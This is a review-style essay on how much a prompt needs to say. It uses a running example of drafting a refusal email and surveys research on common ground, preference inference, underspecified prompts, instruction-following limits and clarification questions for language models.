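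Common ground can make messages much shorter. In *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986), one person described a set of abstract figures so that a partner who could not see them could put matching cards in the same order. Each pair did this six times with the same figures. The average description fell from about 41 words in the first round to about eight in the last. For example, one figure was first described at length as somebody ice skating with both arms out, and later as "the ice skater".

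This is good evidence that a few words can be enough between people with a shared history. But the pairs built that history by talking. One partner offered a phrase, and the two repaired, expanded or replaced it until both accepted it. A model working from a single prompt can't do this, and records of past exchanges are only a partial substitute.

The email also involves two kinds of common ground, one between Ruth and the model and one between Ruth and Daniel. Giving the model records easily extends the first. For the second, the model has to work out which facts Daniel knows and knows that Ruth knows. The budget cut is in the company's files but outside Ruth and Daniel's common ground, so even alluding to it would be a mistake. Their old messages are a fair guide to what they share, but if Daniel told Ruth over lunch that his promotion depends on the merger, no file contains that.

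Grunewald describes a failure of this sort in using Claude to summarise meetings for colleagues. Grunewald gives Claude the full transcript, a carefully written prompt and several earlier summaries as examples, but the new summaries still contain subtle errors. Many seem to come from Claude misjudging who the readers are and what they already know, although the prompt tries to explain this.

### Meaning that forms during writing

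In 1981 the writing researchers Linda Flower and John Hayes published *A Cognitive Process Theory of Writing*, based on recordings of people who thought aloud as they wrote. They found that writers constantly switch among planning, putting ideas into words and reviewing the result, even within a sentence. Many teachers at the time described writing as a series of stages, from planning to drafting to revision. In Flower and Hayes's model, writers also have a network of goals that they keep changing. They add smaller goals to serve the main one, and sometimes replace the main one because of what they have learned by writing.

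These writers would have stated a different meaning in a prompt written at the start than in one written at the end. Grunewald quotes the essayist Paul Graham, who estimates that authors think of half the ideas in an essay while writing it. Grunewald also quotes the editor Clara Collier, who sometimes can't get a transition to work and then realises that the two points should not be next to each other. Collier doubts that a model given the same outline would consider whether the outline was bad.

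The earlier mathematics doesn't cover this case, because it measures how much of a fixed intended meaning gets through, in bits. Suppose Ruth would have realised halfway through writing her email that she ought to ring Daniel instead. If a model writes the email for her and it matches her prompt, the email is accurate by any measure, but Ruth misses the better idea and has no way of knowing that she missed it.

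How often people discover what they mean by writing must depend on the kind of text. They discover little when accepting a wedding invitation, for example. Reading a draft can also provoke new thoughts, as Justis Mills found when revising the abstract of an academic paper. In *Don't let LLMs write for you*, Mills describes giving Claude the paper and the reviewers' comments and getting back an abstract that looked good when skimmed. The draft reminded Mills of the paper and of what the reviewers wanted. But only while writing a new abstract from scratch did Mills notice that Claude's version included things it didn't need and emphasised things that weren't important.

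### Clear prose as evidence of clear thought

Mills's main claim is that readers can't take clear prose as a sign of careful thought when a model wrote it. People who write about something they don't understand produce a mess, Mills argues, until they sort out the underlying idea. A model, however, will write clear prose around an idea that is "vague and stupid". Stafiniak and Claude, replying to Mills, defend writing with a model but do not dispute that this happens.

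One commenter found that the more they had thought about a subject, the messier their writing about it came out, because a web of connected thoughts is hard to put in a line. Someone replied that muddled thinking does basically lead to muddled writing, but that clear thinking often doesn't lead to clear writing, because writing is hard. Another commenter gave the example of the many scientists who have to publish in a language that is not their own and who use AI models to do it.

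Suppose 100 people each write up an idea, and half the ideas are muddled. All 50 muddled ideas produce muddled drafts, but so do 20 of the clear ones, because their authors write badly. Of the 70 muddled drafts, 50, or 71%, come from muddled ideas, so a muddled draft is decent evidence of a muddled idea, but far from proof. The other 30 drafts are clear, and all of them come from clear ideas. If a model then polishes everything, readers get 100 clear texts and can't tell which half is worth reading. The 20 people who had clear ideas but wrote badly now have readable texts, but the 30 who wrote well no longer stand out.

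A draft may not be working because the idea isn't ready. According to the reply in the thread, a writer who goes straight to a model for help usually never considers that possibility.

The LessWrong writer TsviBT goes further, in *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025). Suppose two people think in quite different ways and happen to publish identical texts. One might expect the difference in their thinking not to matter, since the reader sees only the words. TsviBT disagrees, for roughly these reasons:

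  1. Readers can't easily check most of what they read, so they have to rely on whoever wrote it.

  2. A person who asserts something vouches for it. They have reasons for believing it, can answer questions about it, and will lose some reputation if it turns out wrong.

  3. An author who publishes a model's sentences may have no such reasons and no answers to give.

  4. A reader who takes those sentences as the author's own is therefore relying on nothing.

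TsviBT bases the objection on the claim that, as of 2025, a model's text has no thinking of the relevant kind behind it. One commenter thought the objection would hold even if models had minds, because the text would still not be the testimony of the person who publishes it.

TsviBT also asks authors to "just give me the prompt", and explained in the comments that this meant the point itself, not a prompt to run. If the prompt would have been a request for three paragraphs on why countries must enforce their borders, TsviBT would rather read "countries have to enforce borders". Under the data-processing bound, the three paragraphs can't reveal more about the author's thinking than the prompt and the stored context do. If the text contains something surprising that the author has investigated, TsviBT is sure the author could write something better. One commenter disagreed, saying that making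 a text readable is a separate skill that not everyone has.

Another commenter objected that the writer's state of mind matters very little for most kinds of communication. If a future model writes a computer-checked proof, or makes predictions with a better record than any expert's, people will want to read it, provided they know what the model contributed. TsviBT replied that these examples left out important cases, such as people who stake their reputation on claims that are hard to verify, or who tell stories from their own lives. A third commenter imagined two posts that turn out to be a model's work. A 2,000-digit number that disproves a famous conjecture in arithmetic, which anyone can check, would keep its value, but a collection of war veterans' accounts of atrocities would lose all of its value.

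Most writing falls between these two, and writers who let a model word their technical specifications but not their essays seem to make much the same distinction. Willison, for instance, himself writes anything that expresses an opinion or uses the word "I". TsviBT's argument matters for prompt length because it is partly about where a text came from. An author who typed a 400-word prompt for a 400-word essay would have done all the thinking, but a reader who wanted the author's own wording would still prefer the prompt.

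### Requests and shared judgement

AI safety researchers have long worried about requests that leave things out. In Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), the asker's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The asker has an Outcome Pump, a device that brings about any physically possible outcome its owner can specify. It doesn't understand English, so the asker selects the mother from a photograph and specifies that she should get as far as possible from the centre of the building. The device fulfils this request when the gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

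Yudkowsky then tries to repair the wish. If the asker rules out explosions, the mother can still fall from a window and break her neck. If the asker also rules out falls, she can still come out horribly burned. The asker didn't think to exclude these outcomes because no human rescuer would have considered them. A full list of exclusions would have to cover her health, her state of mind, harm to other people and even the life of the family dog, and nobody can predict which of these will matter. Yudkowsky concludes that a wish is safe only if whoever grants it shares all of the asker's standards of judgement, and that someone who shared them would hardly need to hear the wish.

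This resembles the fifth premise of the argument for long prompts, that an author can't tell beforehand which defaults will be wrong. "Don't promise anything" and "don't criticise the plan" are patches of the same kind as "don't explode the building". But the Outcome Pump has no defaults. It searches every possible future without favouring ordinary ones, whereas a language model starts from what people usually write. Nobody has to tell the model that a refusal shouldn't threaten Daniel or reveal his home address. Its defaults already contain a good deal of human judgement, so Ruth needs only a few patches. She can also read the draft before she sends it, whereas the Outcome Pump's user can't check the outcome before it happens.

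Yudkowsky added a note in 2024 objecting to readers who took the essay as a claim that advanced AI would be unable to understand human values. He explains that the essay is about how complicated those values are, and so how much one would have to get an AI to care about. It is therefore not evidence that a model will misunderstand a short prompt.

Shared standards would not be enough for writing, because a model that judged everything exactly as Ruth does would still need her information.

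### Two intentions behind the same edits

The counterargument from stored context holds only if a model can learn an author's standards from records of what the author has done. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot determine what a person wants.

They write π for a person's policy, which specifies what the person would do in every situation. They explain the policy with two hidden parts. The reward function R scores every action in every situation and represents what the person wants. The planner p turns those wants into behaviour, and includes all the person's skill, haste and bias. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π.

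The first result has a one-line proof. Any reward function, however absurd, fits the person's behavior perfectly when paired with a planner that outputs π whatever the reward. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because the result holds even for an observer who knows everything the person would ever do.

The usual remedy for having too many explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair, and show that this fails too. Define the reversed planner −p by the rule −p(R) = p(−R). Then:

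−p(−R) = p(R) = π

Someone who wants something and pursues it reasonably well behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and gets everything backwards. The two explanations are about equally simple, because the second only reverses the goal and the way the person pursues it. Another very simple explanation is that the person wants to do exactly what they do in every situation and never makes a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the explanation a sensible observer would give is more complex than these, because it has to include the strength of each human bias.

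Suppose a model has drafted 40 refusals for an author named Ruth. Each included an offer to reconsider, and she deleted that offer every time.

| What Ruth wants | How she edits | What she does to the offer | What would serve her next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals that settle the matter | Well | Deletes it | Leave the offer out |
| To keep the door open | Badly, because she panics at anything that looks like a commitment | Deletes it | Keep the offer and explain why it is harmless |

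Another 40 deletions would not help to choose between the rows, because both predict them. Most people would choose the first row because they assume that somebody who makes the same edit 40 times means it. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative and argue that it can't come from the record itself. It can also be wrong, since plenty of people apologise in every email and wish they didn't. If Ruth had written to a friend that she hates making promises, that would be further evidence for the first row, but only if the model assumed she meant it.

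Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair", since a few modest assumptions may be enough to infer the rest from data. People constantly judge one another's motives and often agree, so they must already share such assumptions. A language model is trained on a great deal of writing about people's motives, and may well have learned the same assumptions.

The result also matters less if the aim is only to write what Ruth would accept. Both rows predict that she will delete the offer, so a model that leaves it out will satisfy her either way. The result matters if Ruth could get her own intended meaning wrong when she edits. In practice, a lack of varied examples is likely to cause trouble first. If the 40 refusals all went to salespeople, they are weak evidence of how she would treat an old friend.

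### Judging the text without its author

One school of criticism disregards the author's intention. In *The Intentional Fallacy* (1946), the literary scholar W. K. Wimsatt and the philosopher Monroe Beardsley argued that an author's intention is neither available nor desirable as a standard for judging a literary work. If the poet succeeded, the poem shows what he was trying to do, and if he failed, his plans are not evidence about the poem. In their view, a poem's meaning is public because it depends on the language and on what readers can find in the poem. They thought that if a critic wrote to T. S. Eliot to ask what he had in mind in a line, his answer would have nothing to do with the poem. One of the commenters who disagreed with TsviBT takes a similar view of prose in general, and cares about what the words mean regardless of how they were produced.

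On this view, a generated text should be judged by whether it is good, not by whether it matches what the author intended beforehand. A novelist who liked a model's unexpected ending could keep it. Tacit knowledge would matter only if it made the text better, and it would be no loss if the author discovered nothing while writing. Prompts could usually be shorter, because any good text on the subject would be acceptable, including many the author would never have thought of.

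But Wimsatt and Beardsley were writing about literature, and they made an exception for practical messages, which they thought succeed only if the reader correctly infers the intention. Most of what people ask models to draft at work is practical in this sense. A wrong default is even more serious in these messages because the reader can hold the sender to the public meaning of the words. If Ruth sends an email offering to revisit the plan next quarter, Daniel is entitled to take that as a promise, even if she didn't mean to make one.

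The choice of test also affects how to interpret experiments on generated writing. Outside judges can rate whether a draft is clear, polite and persuasive. They would probably rate the stock refusal to Daniel highly, and only Ruth could tell them what was wrong with it.

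## Experiments that change how much the prompt says

Researchers have tested the cost of an incomplete prompt mostly by working backwards. They start with a prompt that contains everything the task needs, remove a known detail, and give both versions to a model. They then score both outputs against the complete prompt. If q is the complete prompt, q′ is the shortened one, a(q) is the model's output for q, and S(a; q) is the score of output a as a response to q, then:

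effect of the omission = average of [ S(a(q′); q) − S(a(q); q) ]

Both scores use q as the standard. A stock refusal would get full marks against Ruth's one-line prompt and lose marks only against a prompt that also said "promise nothing". The method therefore measures how far the output is from what the person wanted, as long as the complete prompt records that.

### Research questions with details removed

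Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, applied this method to deep research agents, which use a language model to search the web, read documents and write a long answer with citations. To find out what people leave out, they first collected two weeks of questions that three junior researchers in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science asked an agent about their own work. If an answer disappointed them, the junior researchers rewrote the question and resubmitted it until they were satisfied. The agent could not hold a conversation, so every rewrite had to make sense by itself.

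This produced 203 pairs of first and final questions. In 176 of them, the final question added information missing from the first. Of those 176 first questions, 45% lacked scope, such as a period, place or population; 37% lacked a precise technical term; and 33% lacked a preference, such as the criteria for a comparison. About a fifth lacked more than one of these. The 176 out of 203 does not measure how often people write incomplete questions, because participants shared only conversations in which the first answer was unsatisfactory.

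Wen and colleagues then had a model remove the same kinds of information from questions in three benchmarks, or standard test sets, using 500 questions from ResearchQA, three parts of ScholarQA-Bench and all of DeepResearch Bench. To check that the shortened questions were realistic, they applied the same procedure to the junior researchers' final questions and asked GPT-4o to distinguish the results from the questions the researchers had first typed. GPT-4o was right 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another, compared with 50% for guessing.

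Three agents answered both versions. DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch are fairly small models trained for this kind of work, and the third agent was GPT-5.4 with the same search tools as DR Tulu. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how well it met the needs in the complete question. The table gives the average scores for the complete questions and for those missing all three kinds of information.

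| Agent | ResearchQA | ScholarQA-Bench | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.79 → 0.29 | 0.48 → 0.31 | 0.46 → 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.61 → 0.22 | 0.52 → 0.38 | 0.39 → 0.21 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.84 → 0.33 | 0.44 → 0.21 | 0.43 → 0.26 |

The scores fell by 26% to 65%. Removing only the scope or only the technical terms also clearly lowered them in most cases. Removing only the preferences had a smaller effect, often too small to distinguish from chance.

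One question asked about using tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, as a mist for patients who bleed after having their tonsils out. DR Tulu's answer scored 0.83. When the question no longer mentioned tonsils, the answer was largely about patients who cough up blood from their lungs, and it scored 0.42. But some omissions did no harm. When a question about how methotrexate treats "moderate-to-severe" eczema no longer included those words, the answer still discussed severe cases, as the asker wanted, and kept its perfect score.

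The shortened questions did not make the citations significantly worse. Wen and colleagues measured citation precision, the share of cited documents that support the claims they are attached to, for two of the agents on two of the benchmarks. With the most incomplete questions, it rose from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and fell from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4, but neither change was statistically significant. A reader who checks an answer's citations would therefore not discover that it answers a different question from the one the asker had in mind.

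When the questions were most incomplete, 48% to 93% of responses, depending on the agent and the benchmark, showed no sign that the agent had noticed anything missing. DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch asked the user for more information in at most 2% of cases, and GPT-5.4 did so in 13% to 18%. Asking probably lowered GPT-5.4's scores, since a reply that only asks a question contains little of what the complete question called for. Sometimes an agent stated an assumption and carried on. In three of the four conditions, the scores of those answers fell more than the scores of answers from agents that noticed nothing, perhaps because agents notice only the worst gaps.

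Wen and colleagues also checked whether each word in the agents' searches had appeared in the user's question, in an earlier search or in a document the agent had already found. With incomplete questions, fewer words came from the question, and in most comparisons more came from none of these sources, which suggests that the model was drawing on its training. Part of this shift occurs because a shorter question has fewer words to reuse. But the agents could have taken the missing words from the documents they were reading. With the most incomplete questions, they found more new documents, yet no agent took more terms from those documents, and two took fewer.

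*What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) takes 653 incomplete questions about images that people asked on Korean online forums and pairs each with a rewritten version that makes the question explicit. Across 39 models, the explicit versions raised scores by 8 to 22 percentage points. Models with web search did worse on the original questions than models without it did on the explicit ones. This may be because much of the missing information was known only to the asker, so a search couldn't find it.

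### Requirements that models guess

A short prompt is safer when the model is good at guessing what the prompt leaves out. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models meet requirements that their prompts don't state. They looked at prompts that software developers write once and use for thousands of customers, for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. For each task they collected 20 plausible requirements, such as warning travellers about the weather. They took these from existing prompts, a model's suggestions and smaller models' mistakes, and kept only those that at least one of three people considered important. Each prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements, and a program or a second model checked the outputs against all 20.

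Models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time in 41.1% of cases. On average, leaving a requirement out lowered how often models met it by 22.6%, and in the worst case by 93.1%. These figures combine different kinds of requirements. Models reliably guessed 70.7% of requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9% of those that apply in particular circumstances, such as the weather warning.

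These results roughly test the assumption, in the earlier calculation with thirty choices, that each default had an 80% chance of being right. Yang and colleagues do not report a directly comparable average, but their figures suggest that models met a typical unstated requirement perhaps two-thirds of the time. Some of the requirements came from known mistakes, which lowers the figure. Current models probably do better, because the models tested (GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3) are now old, and o3-mini guessed more of the requirements correctly than Llama did.

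The failures were also concentrated in certain requirements, which helps authors who know which ones those are. The developers apparently did not know, since models would have met 65.2% of the requirements that came from existing prompts without being told. This supports the fifth premise of the argument for long prompts, that authors cannot tell which defaults will be wrong, although some developers may have stated the obvious on purpose to be safe.

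Models' correct guesses were also less stable than their compliance with stated requirements. When a developer replaced a model with a newer version, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. For example, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce easily skimmed text between its May and August 2024 versions. Changing the other requirements in the prompt also affected the guesses. An author who has learned a model's defaults may therefore have to relearn some of them after an update.

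This matters less for somebody like Ruth, who needs one good email and can read it before she sends it. Yang and colleagues likewise consider incomplete prompts a much more serious problem for developers, who never see most of the outputs.

### Trying to recover the missing information

Better instructions might help a model work out what a prompt leaves out. Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026) tested this in *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, using complete and incomplete versions of questions in mathematics, medicine and programming. They ran two automatic prompt optimisers, which try many wordings of the instructions and keep those that give the most correct answers. They also tested a method that restored the missing information. The figures are the percentages of questions that GPT-4.1 mini answered correctly.

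| Test | Incomplete question | Best result from an optimiser | Information restored | Complete question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice mathematics | 24.8 | 45.5 | 89.1 | 94.1 |
| School word problems | 1.1 | 4.2 | 90.6 | 96.4 |
| Medical questions | 87.7 | 87.9 | 90.4 | 98.6 |
| Short programs | 33.9 | 37.8 | 87.6 | 77.0 |

The failure is clearest in the word problems, whose incomplete versions contained only the final question, without the numbers needed to answer it. GPT-4.1 mini declined to answer 94.6% of them. One optimiser found instructions that cut this to 15.8%, but the share of correct answers barely moved, from 1.1% to 1.2%. The new instructions made the model guess more often but gave it no information to base a guess on. The data-processing inequality predicts this, because instructions that are the same for every question can't carry information about a particular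 one.

The optimisers did better on the mathematics questions, which still included four possible answers, so the model scored higher once it stopped declining to choose one. The model got 87.7% of the medical questions right without details that the benchmark treats as critical, so those questions were hardly incomplete in practice.

Richter and colleagues had a second model play the user and write a fuller prompt to restore the missing information. The model followed a guideline, developed by trial and error on other examples, that listed what a good prompt for this kind of task should mention. Unlike a real user, the simulated user didn't already know the facts of the problem and had to get them from the reference answer, so it might have copied the answer into the prompt.

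While developing the guidelines, Richter and colleagues tried to keep prompts from giving away the answer by rejecting any that shared too many short strings of characters with the reference answer or contained phrases such as "the final answer is". They also asked another model to reconstruct the reference answer from each finished prompt. For mathematics and medicine, reconstructions from the restored prompts were about as close to the reference as those from the original complete questions, so the restored prompts did not seem to give away more than an ordinary complete question does. However, the character check can miss an answer that the prompt states in other words, and no real users took part.

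For the short programs, the restored prompts contained more of the answer. They also scored more than ten points higher than the supposedly complete descriptions, because those descriptions had gaps of their own. One describes a function that checks whether a string represents an integer, but the tests also require it to return the special value "None" for an empty string, an accident of how the reference program was written. No model could work that out from the description, and a prompt that mentions it specifies more of the program itself.

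A complete prompt therefore contains much more of the result in some tasks than in others. A word problem can include every necessary number without including the solution, because the model can calculate it. If somebody wants a program with particular quirks, the prompt has to describe each one, and Gabriella Gonzalez's complaint that a detailed specification is already code begins to apply. Ruth's wish to promise nothing is like one of these quirks because the model cannot derive it from anything else, but it takes only two words to state.

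### How many instructions a model can follow

Even a very long prompt is safe only if the model follows everything in it. Yang and colleagues found that models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. When the prompt stated 19 requirements together, GPT-4o met each one 85.0% of the time on average, and Llama 3.3 did so 79.7% of the time. A few of the requirements conflicted with each other, but compliance also fell for many that had no obvious conflict. For example, GPT-4o largely stopped using analogies and examples when the prompt included many other requirements.

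Other studies have found the same decline with different tasks. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, reviews a test called IFScale, which asks for a business report that includes up to 500 given words. With 500 words, even the best of 20 models included only 68% of them. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, were almost perfect up to a certain number of instructions and then got worse quickly. Others declined steadily from the beginning. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) varied the number of rules from 10 to 160, as well as their format and place in the prompt. By 80 rules, according to Kutomanov's summary, almost every answer from each of the five models broke at least one rule, whatever the format.

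Kutomanov wanted a measure that did not depend on how hard the individual instructions were, so the test uses meaningless text and rules that each replace one word with another, which lets a program check every replacement. GPT-4o mini could follow about 37 rules while making 95% of replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, it could follow only about half as many.

The kind of instruction matters as well as the number. Harada and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, found that GPT-4o, given a single instruction, always obeyed a ban on commas but used a particular character the required number of times in only 62% of cases. With ten instructions at once, a model acting as judge rated 65.7% of the answers as following all ten, while a program found that only 21.3% did. Studies that rely on a model's judgement may therefore overstate how well models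 follow instructions.

These limits change the earlier calculation, which treated a choice as settled once the author had stated it. Suppose an author states all 30 choices and the model follows each instruction 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that the whole draft is right is then 0.95 to the power 30, or 21%. If the model follows each instruction 99% of the time, the chance is 74%. At GPT-4o's rate of 85% for 19 requirements, only about one draft in 20 would meet all 19. So the 300-word prompt would not guarantee a correct draft, and somebody would still need to read the result.

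Newer models do better. In AdvancedIF, a set of conversations with up to 20 criteria each, GPT-5 met every criterion in 77.9% of cases, although a model did the judging. Most published limits come from tests of 2024 and 2025 models, so the exact numbers are probably too pessimistic for the best models of late 2026. These models may well be able to follow thirty instructions about an email. They are more likely to still have trouble with prompts that contain hundreds of rules.

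Ruth's instructions are also of a kind that is easy to follow. According to Kutomanov's review, a 2026 experiment by Mittal added instructions about form to increasingly difficult tasks. As the tasks got harder, compliance hardly fell for prohibitions and fell most for instructions about the end of the answer. Two of Ruth's three additions, to give no reason and to promise nothing, are prohibitions. But Mittal also found that an instruction about form could make a model do worse at the task itself. One model's accuracy on school word problems fell from 93% to 27%.

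Leaving requirements out of a prompt can improve the result. Yang and colleagues tested this by having a program search for the best subset of requirements to include. Starting from prompts that stated 19 requirements, the program raised Llama 3.3's average accuracy by 3.8% while making the prompts 41% to 45% shorter. It tended to drop requirements that the model would have met anyway. However, the search required a full list of requirements and an automatic check for each, which an author writing a single email doesn't have.

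### When removing a detail corrects the answer

Yang and colleagues' shorter prompts worked better mainly because they were less redundant. Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) report in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* that even removing real information sometimes turned a wrong program into a right one.

In one experiment, ten models were given two sets of programming problems. HumanEval has 164 problems with very short descriptions. The other set was 1,055 competition problems from LiveCodeBench, whose long descriptions include examples, limits on the inputs and notes on format. Each problem was altered in three ways, giving one version with a constraint removed, one with vaguer words and one with typing errors.

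Removing a constraint lowered the share of correct programs by an average of 11.8 percentage points on HumanEval but only 0.9 points on LiveCodeBench. Akli and colleagues attribute the difference to repetition, since a worked example may still show a rule that the text omits. This is plausible, and it suggests that an author can protect an important point by making it in two ways. But the weaker models already failed most of the LiveCodeBench problems, so their scores could not fall far. GPT-5 mini, which solved about half of them, lost 4.0 points there and 9.7 on HumanEval.

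The small average on LiveCodeBench also combines losses and gains. Removing a constraint broke about 39 correct programs per model and corrected about 29 wrong ones. In one problem, the task is to find the shortest route that visits every city in a road network. Given the original description, which says that a road can be up to a billion units long, the model used a formula that subtracts the longest single road. That formula works only for some networks. The model correctly subtracted the longest path once the limit was removed. Akli and colleagues think the large number led the model to a familiar but unsuitable solution. In another problem, replacing "currency" with "resource" led a model to carry out a series of exchanges in the right order.

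These explanations are guesses made after seeing the results. Each model wrote only one program for each version of a prompt, and almost any change to a prompt will alter some outputs by chance. Akli and colleagues try to rule out chance by pointing to cases where at least two models improved on the same problem. There were 27 such cases for removed constraints and 69 for vaguer words, and in 47 of these 96 no other model got worse.

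That safeguard is weaker than it appears. If each model's corrections had fallen at random among the 1,055 problems, about 31 problems would have improved in two or more models after a constraint was removed, and about 58 after the wording became vaguer. The actual numbers are close to these. Chance would produce even more overlap if some problems are easier to tip from wrong to right than others, which seems likely. So the study shows that removing a detail can be followed by a better answer, but gives little reason to think that the detail caused the earlier mistake. It also gives authors no way to tell which true statements to leave out.

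Something similar could happen in prose. If Ruth explains her position by telling the model that the company will cut the survey budget, the email is more likely to hint at the cut. Leaving the fact out would be safer than including it with an instruction to keep it secret, though none of these experiments tested that.

### Whether more detail narrows the output

Each detail added to a prompt should narrow the range of texts an AI might write. *Prompting the Unknown* (2026) proves a version of this in a mathematical model of prompts and responses, where uncertainty about the response falls as the prompt contains more information relevant to the task.

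In practice, the range doesn't always shrink. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure it by the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens that a model has to choose from at each step. If H is the entropy of the output, meaning its average surprisal, and N is its length in tokens, then:

branching factor = 2^(H/N), with H in bits

A branching factor of 12 means that each token carries about 3.6 bits, and one of 1.2 means about 0.26 bits. Chenghao Yang's 2026 dissertation *Beyond Surface Alignment*, which extends this work, reports that a more detailed prompt can raise the branching factor. In Yang's example, the model has to write about a topic while avoiding a list of forbidden words. Yang suggests that models may have trouble processing negative instructions, but does not claim to have shown this. The experiments used Llama 2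 and Llama 3 models.

The proof and the measurements need not conflict, because they concern different quantities. A ban on the obvious words gives the model more information about what the author wants, but it also forces the model to choose among less obvious words, possibly many. The branching factor counts different wordings separately even if they mean the same thing. Ruth wouldn't mind if "promise nothing" gave her more varied drafts, as long as none contained a promise.

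The opposite case, where outputs agree even though the prompt is unclear, is more dangerous for authors. In both of these studies, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions affected the branching factor more than the prompt did. This training typically cut the branching factor to between a half and a fifth of its earlier value, and at the beginning of an output it could fall from 12 to 1.2. A model with so few options will tend to write much the same thing each time. If Ruth asks for five drafts and all five offer to revisit the plan next quarter, she can conclude that the model has a strong default, but not that her prompt was clear.

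### Tasks without a complete prompt

All the experiments that remove details have to start from a full account of what is wanted, such as the full statement of a word problem, the tests for a program, or the list of what a good answer to a benchmark question contains. Even these accounts are complete partly by convention, as the function that had to return "None" shows.

It may be impossible to state everything an author means. An experimenter could ask Ruth to list everything that matters about her email and then delete items from the list, but the list would contain only what she had managed to put into words. The experiment would measure the effect of omitting those items, but not the effect of omitting her habit of writing "I can't make this work" instead of "this won't work", because she would never have listed it.

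The 203 pairs of questions that Wen and colleagues collected come closest to what real authors write, since the three researchers decided for themselves when an answer was good enough. But they wrote their final questions after reading at least one long answer. Somebody who asks about note-taking software may want a comparison of two particular programs only after reading a report on it, so they could not have asked for one in their first question. A longer first prompt would not have helped with additions of this kind, and we can't tell from the pairs how many there were.

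The scores also suit research reports better than letters. Wen and colleagues mostly reward an answer for covering what the question called for, but Ruth's main worry is that her email will include a sentence it shouldn't. An extra offer to look at the plan again would do little harm in a research report, but it would be the most serious mistake in her email.

None of the models in these experiments had access to the asker's records. The agents could search the web, but they couldn't open the junior researchers' notes or drafts, which might have contained the missing population or technical term. The results therefore show how much an incomplete prompt lowers scores when the model can't consult those records.

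## Experiments with questions, drafts and corrections

A model can ask Ruth a question before it writes, and she can read the draft and ask for changes. Either can save her a lot of typing. The argument for long prompts leaves out both because it assumes that the author writes one prompt and gets one text back.

### What an answer or a correction is worth

A yes-or-no answer supplies one bit if both answers are equally likely, and less otherwise. If the model has an 80% chance of guessing Ruth's answer, the answer supplies 0.7 bits on average. At 95%, it supplies 0.3. Picking one of eight drafts supplies at most three bits. A ten-word correction can carry about 40 bits at the rate of ordinary prose, though some of that will repeat what the model could have guessed. A correction also lets Ruth choose the subject, whereas a question helps only if the model asks about the right point.

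In the thirty-choice example, an author who couldn't predict which defaults would fail had to type 300 words of instructions for a 400-word text. A draft shows which defaults failed, six on average, so the author can replace those instructions with about 60 words of corrections. The table compares the alternatives, assuming that a question, like an instruction, takes ten words.

| Method | Words the author reads | Words the author types | Main weakness |
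|---|---|---|---|
| State all 30 choices in advance | 0 | 300 | The author may forget one |
| Answer 30 yes-or-no questions | 300 | 30 | The model may not ask about the right points |
| Pick the best of eight drafts | 3,200 | 1 | The best draft still gets about three choices wrong |
| Correct one draft | 400 | 60 | The author may overlook an error |

Someone who types 40 words a minute and reads 240 would need seven and a half minutes to type the full instructions, but just over three minutes to read the draft and type the corrections. Checking the revised draft would take nearly two minutes more.

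This undermines the fifth premise of the argument, because the author no longer has to know in advance which defaults will be wrong. But the author has to notice the wrong ones afterwards. If Ruth notices each wrong choice 90% of the time, and the model carries out all her corrections, the final text is completely right 55% of the time. If she notices each one only 50% of the time, that falls to 4%.

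### Whether models know when to ask

A model that asked about the right points could spare Ruth a faulty draft. In 2023 Belinda Li and colleagues proposed that language models interview people about their preferences. But the research agents that Wen and colleagues tested usually went ahead without asking, and models vary widely in how readily they ask. In *Generation Space Size* (2025), two small models answered each of the same 871 prompts ten times. Llama-8B-Instruct asked for more information at least once on 124 of the prompts, and Qwen3-8B did so on 382.

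Software can decide when to ask the user for clarification by having a model answer the same prompt several times. If the answers disagree, the prompt was probably unclear, and the software can ask about the difference. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested this on 378 short programming tasks, using ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory versions of their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-32B each wrote ten programs for every description. Two programs counted as the same if they gave the same results on all the test inputs.

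Unclear descriptions produced more disagreement on average. But in 50% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of flaw, all ten programs behaved identically. In 23% to 55% of the tasks, all ten were wrong in the same way, compared with roughly 10% for the original descriptions. With no disagreement between the programs, the software would not have asked a question in these cases.

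One of the original tasks asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number every time, but the tests required the largest whole number. Most people would probably have read the task as Claude did, so some of these failures reflect odd requirements rather than poor judgement, though asking the author matters most when a requirement is odd.

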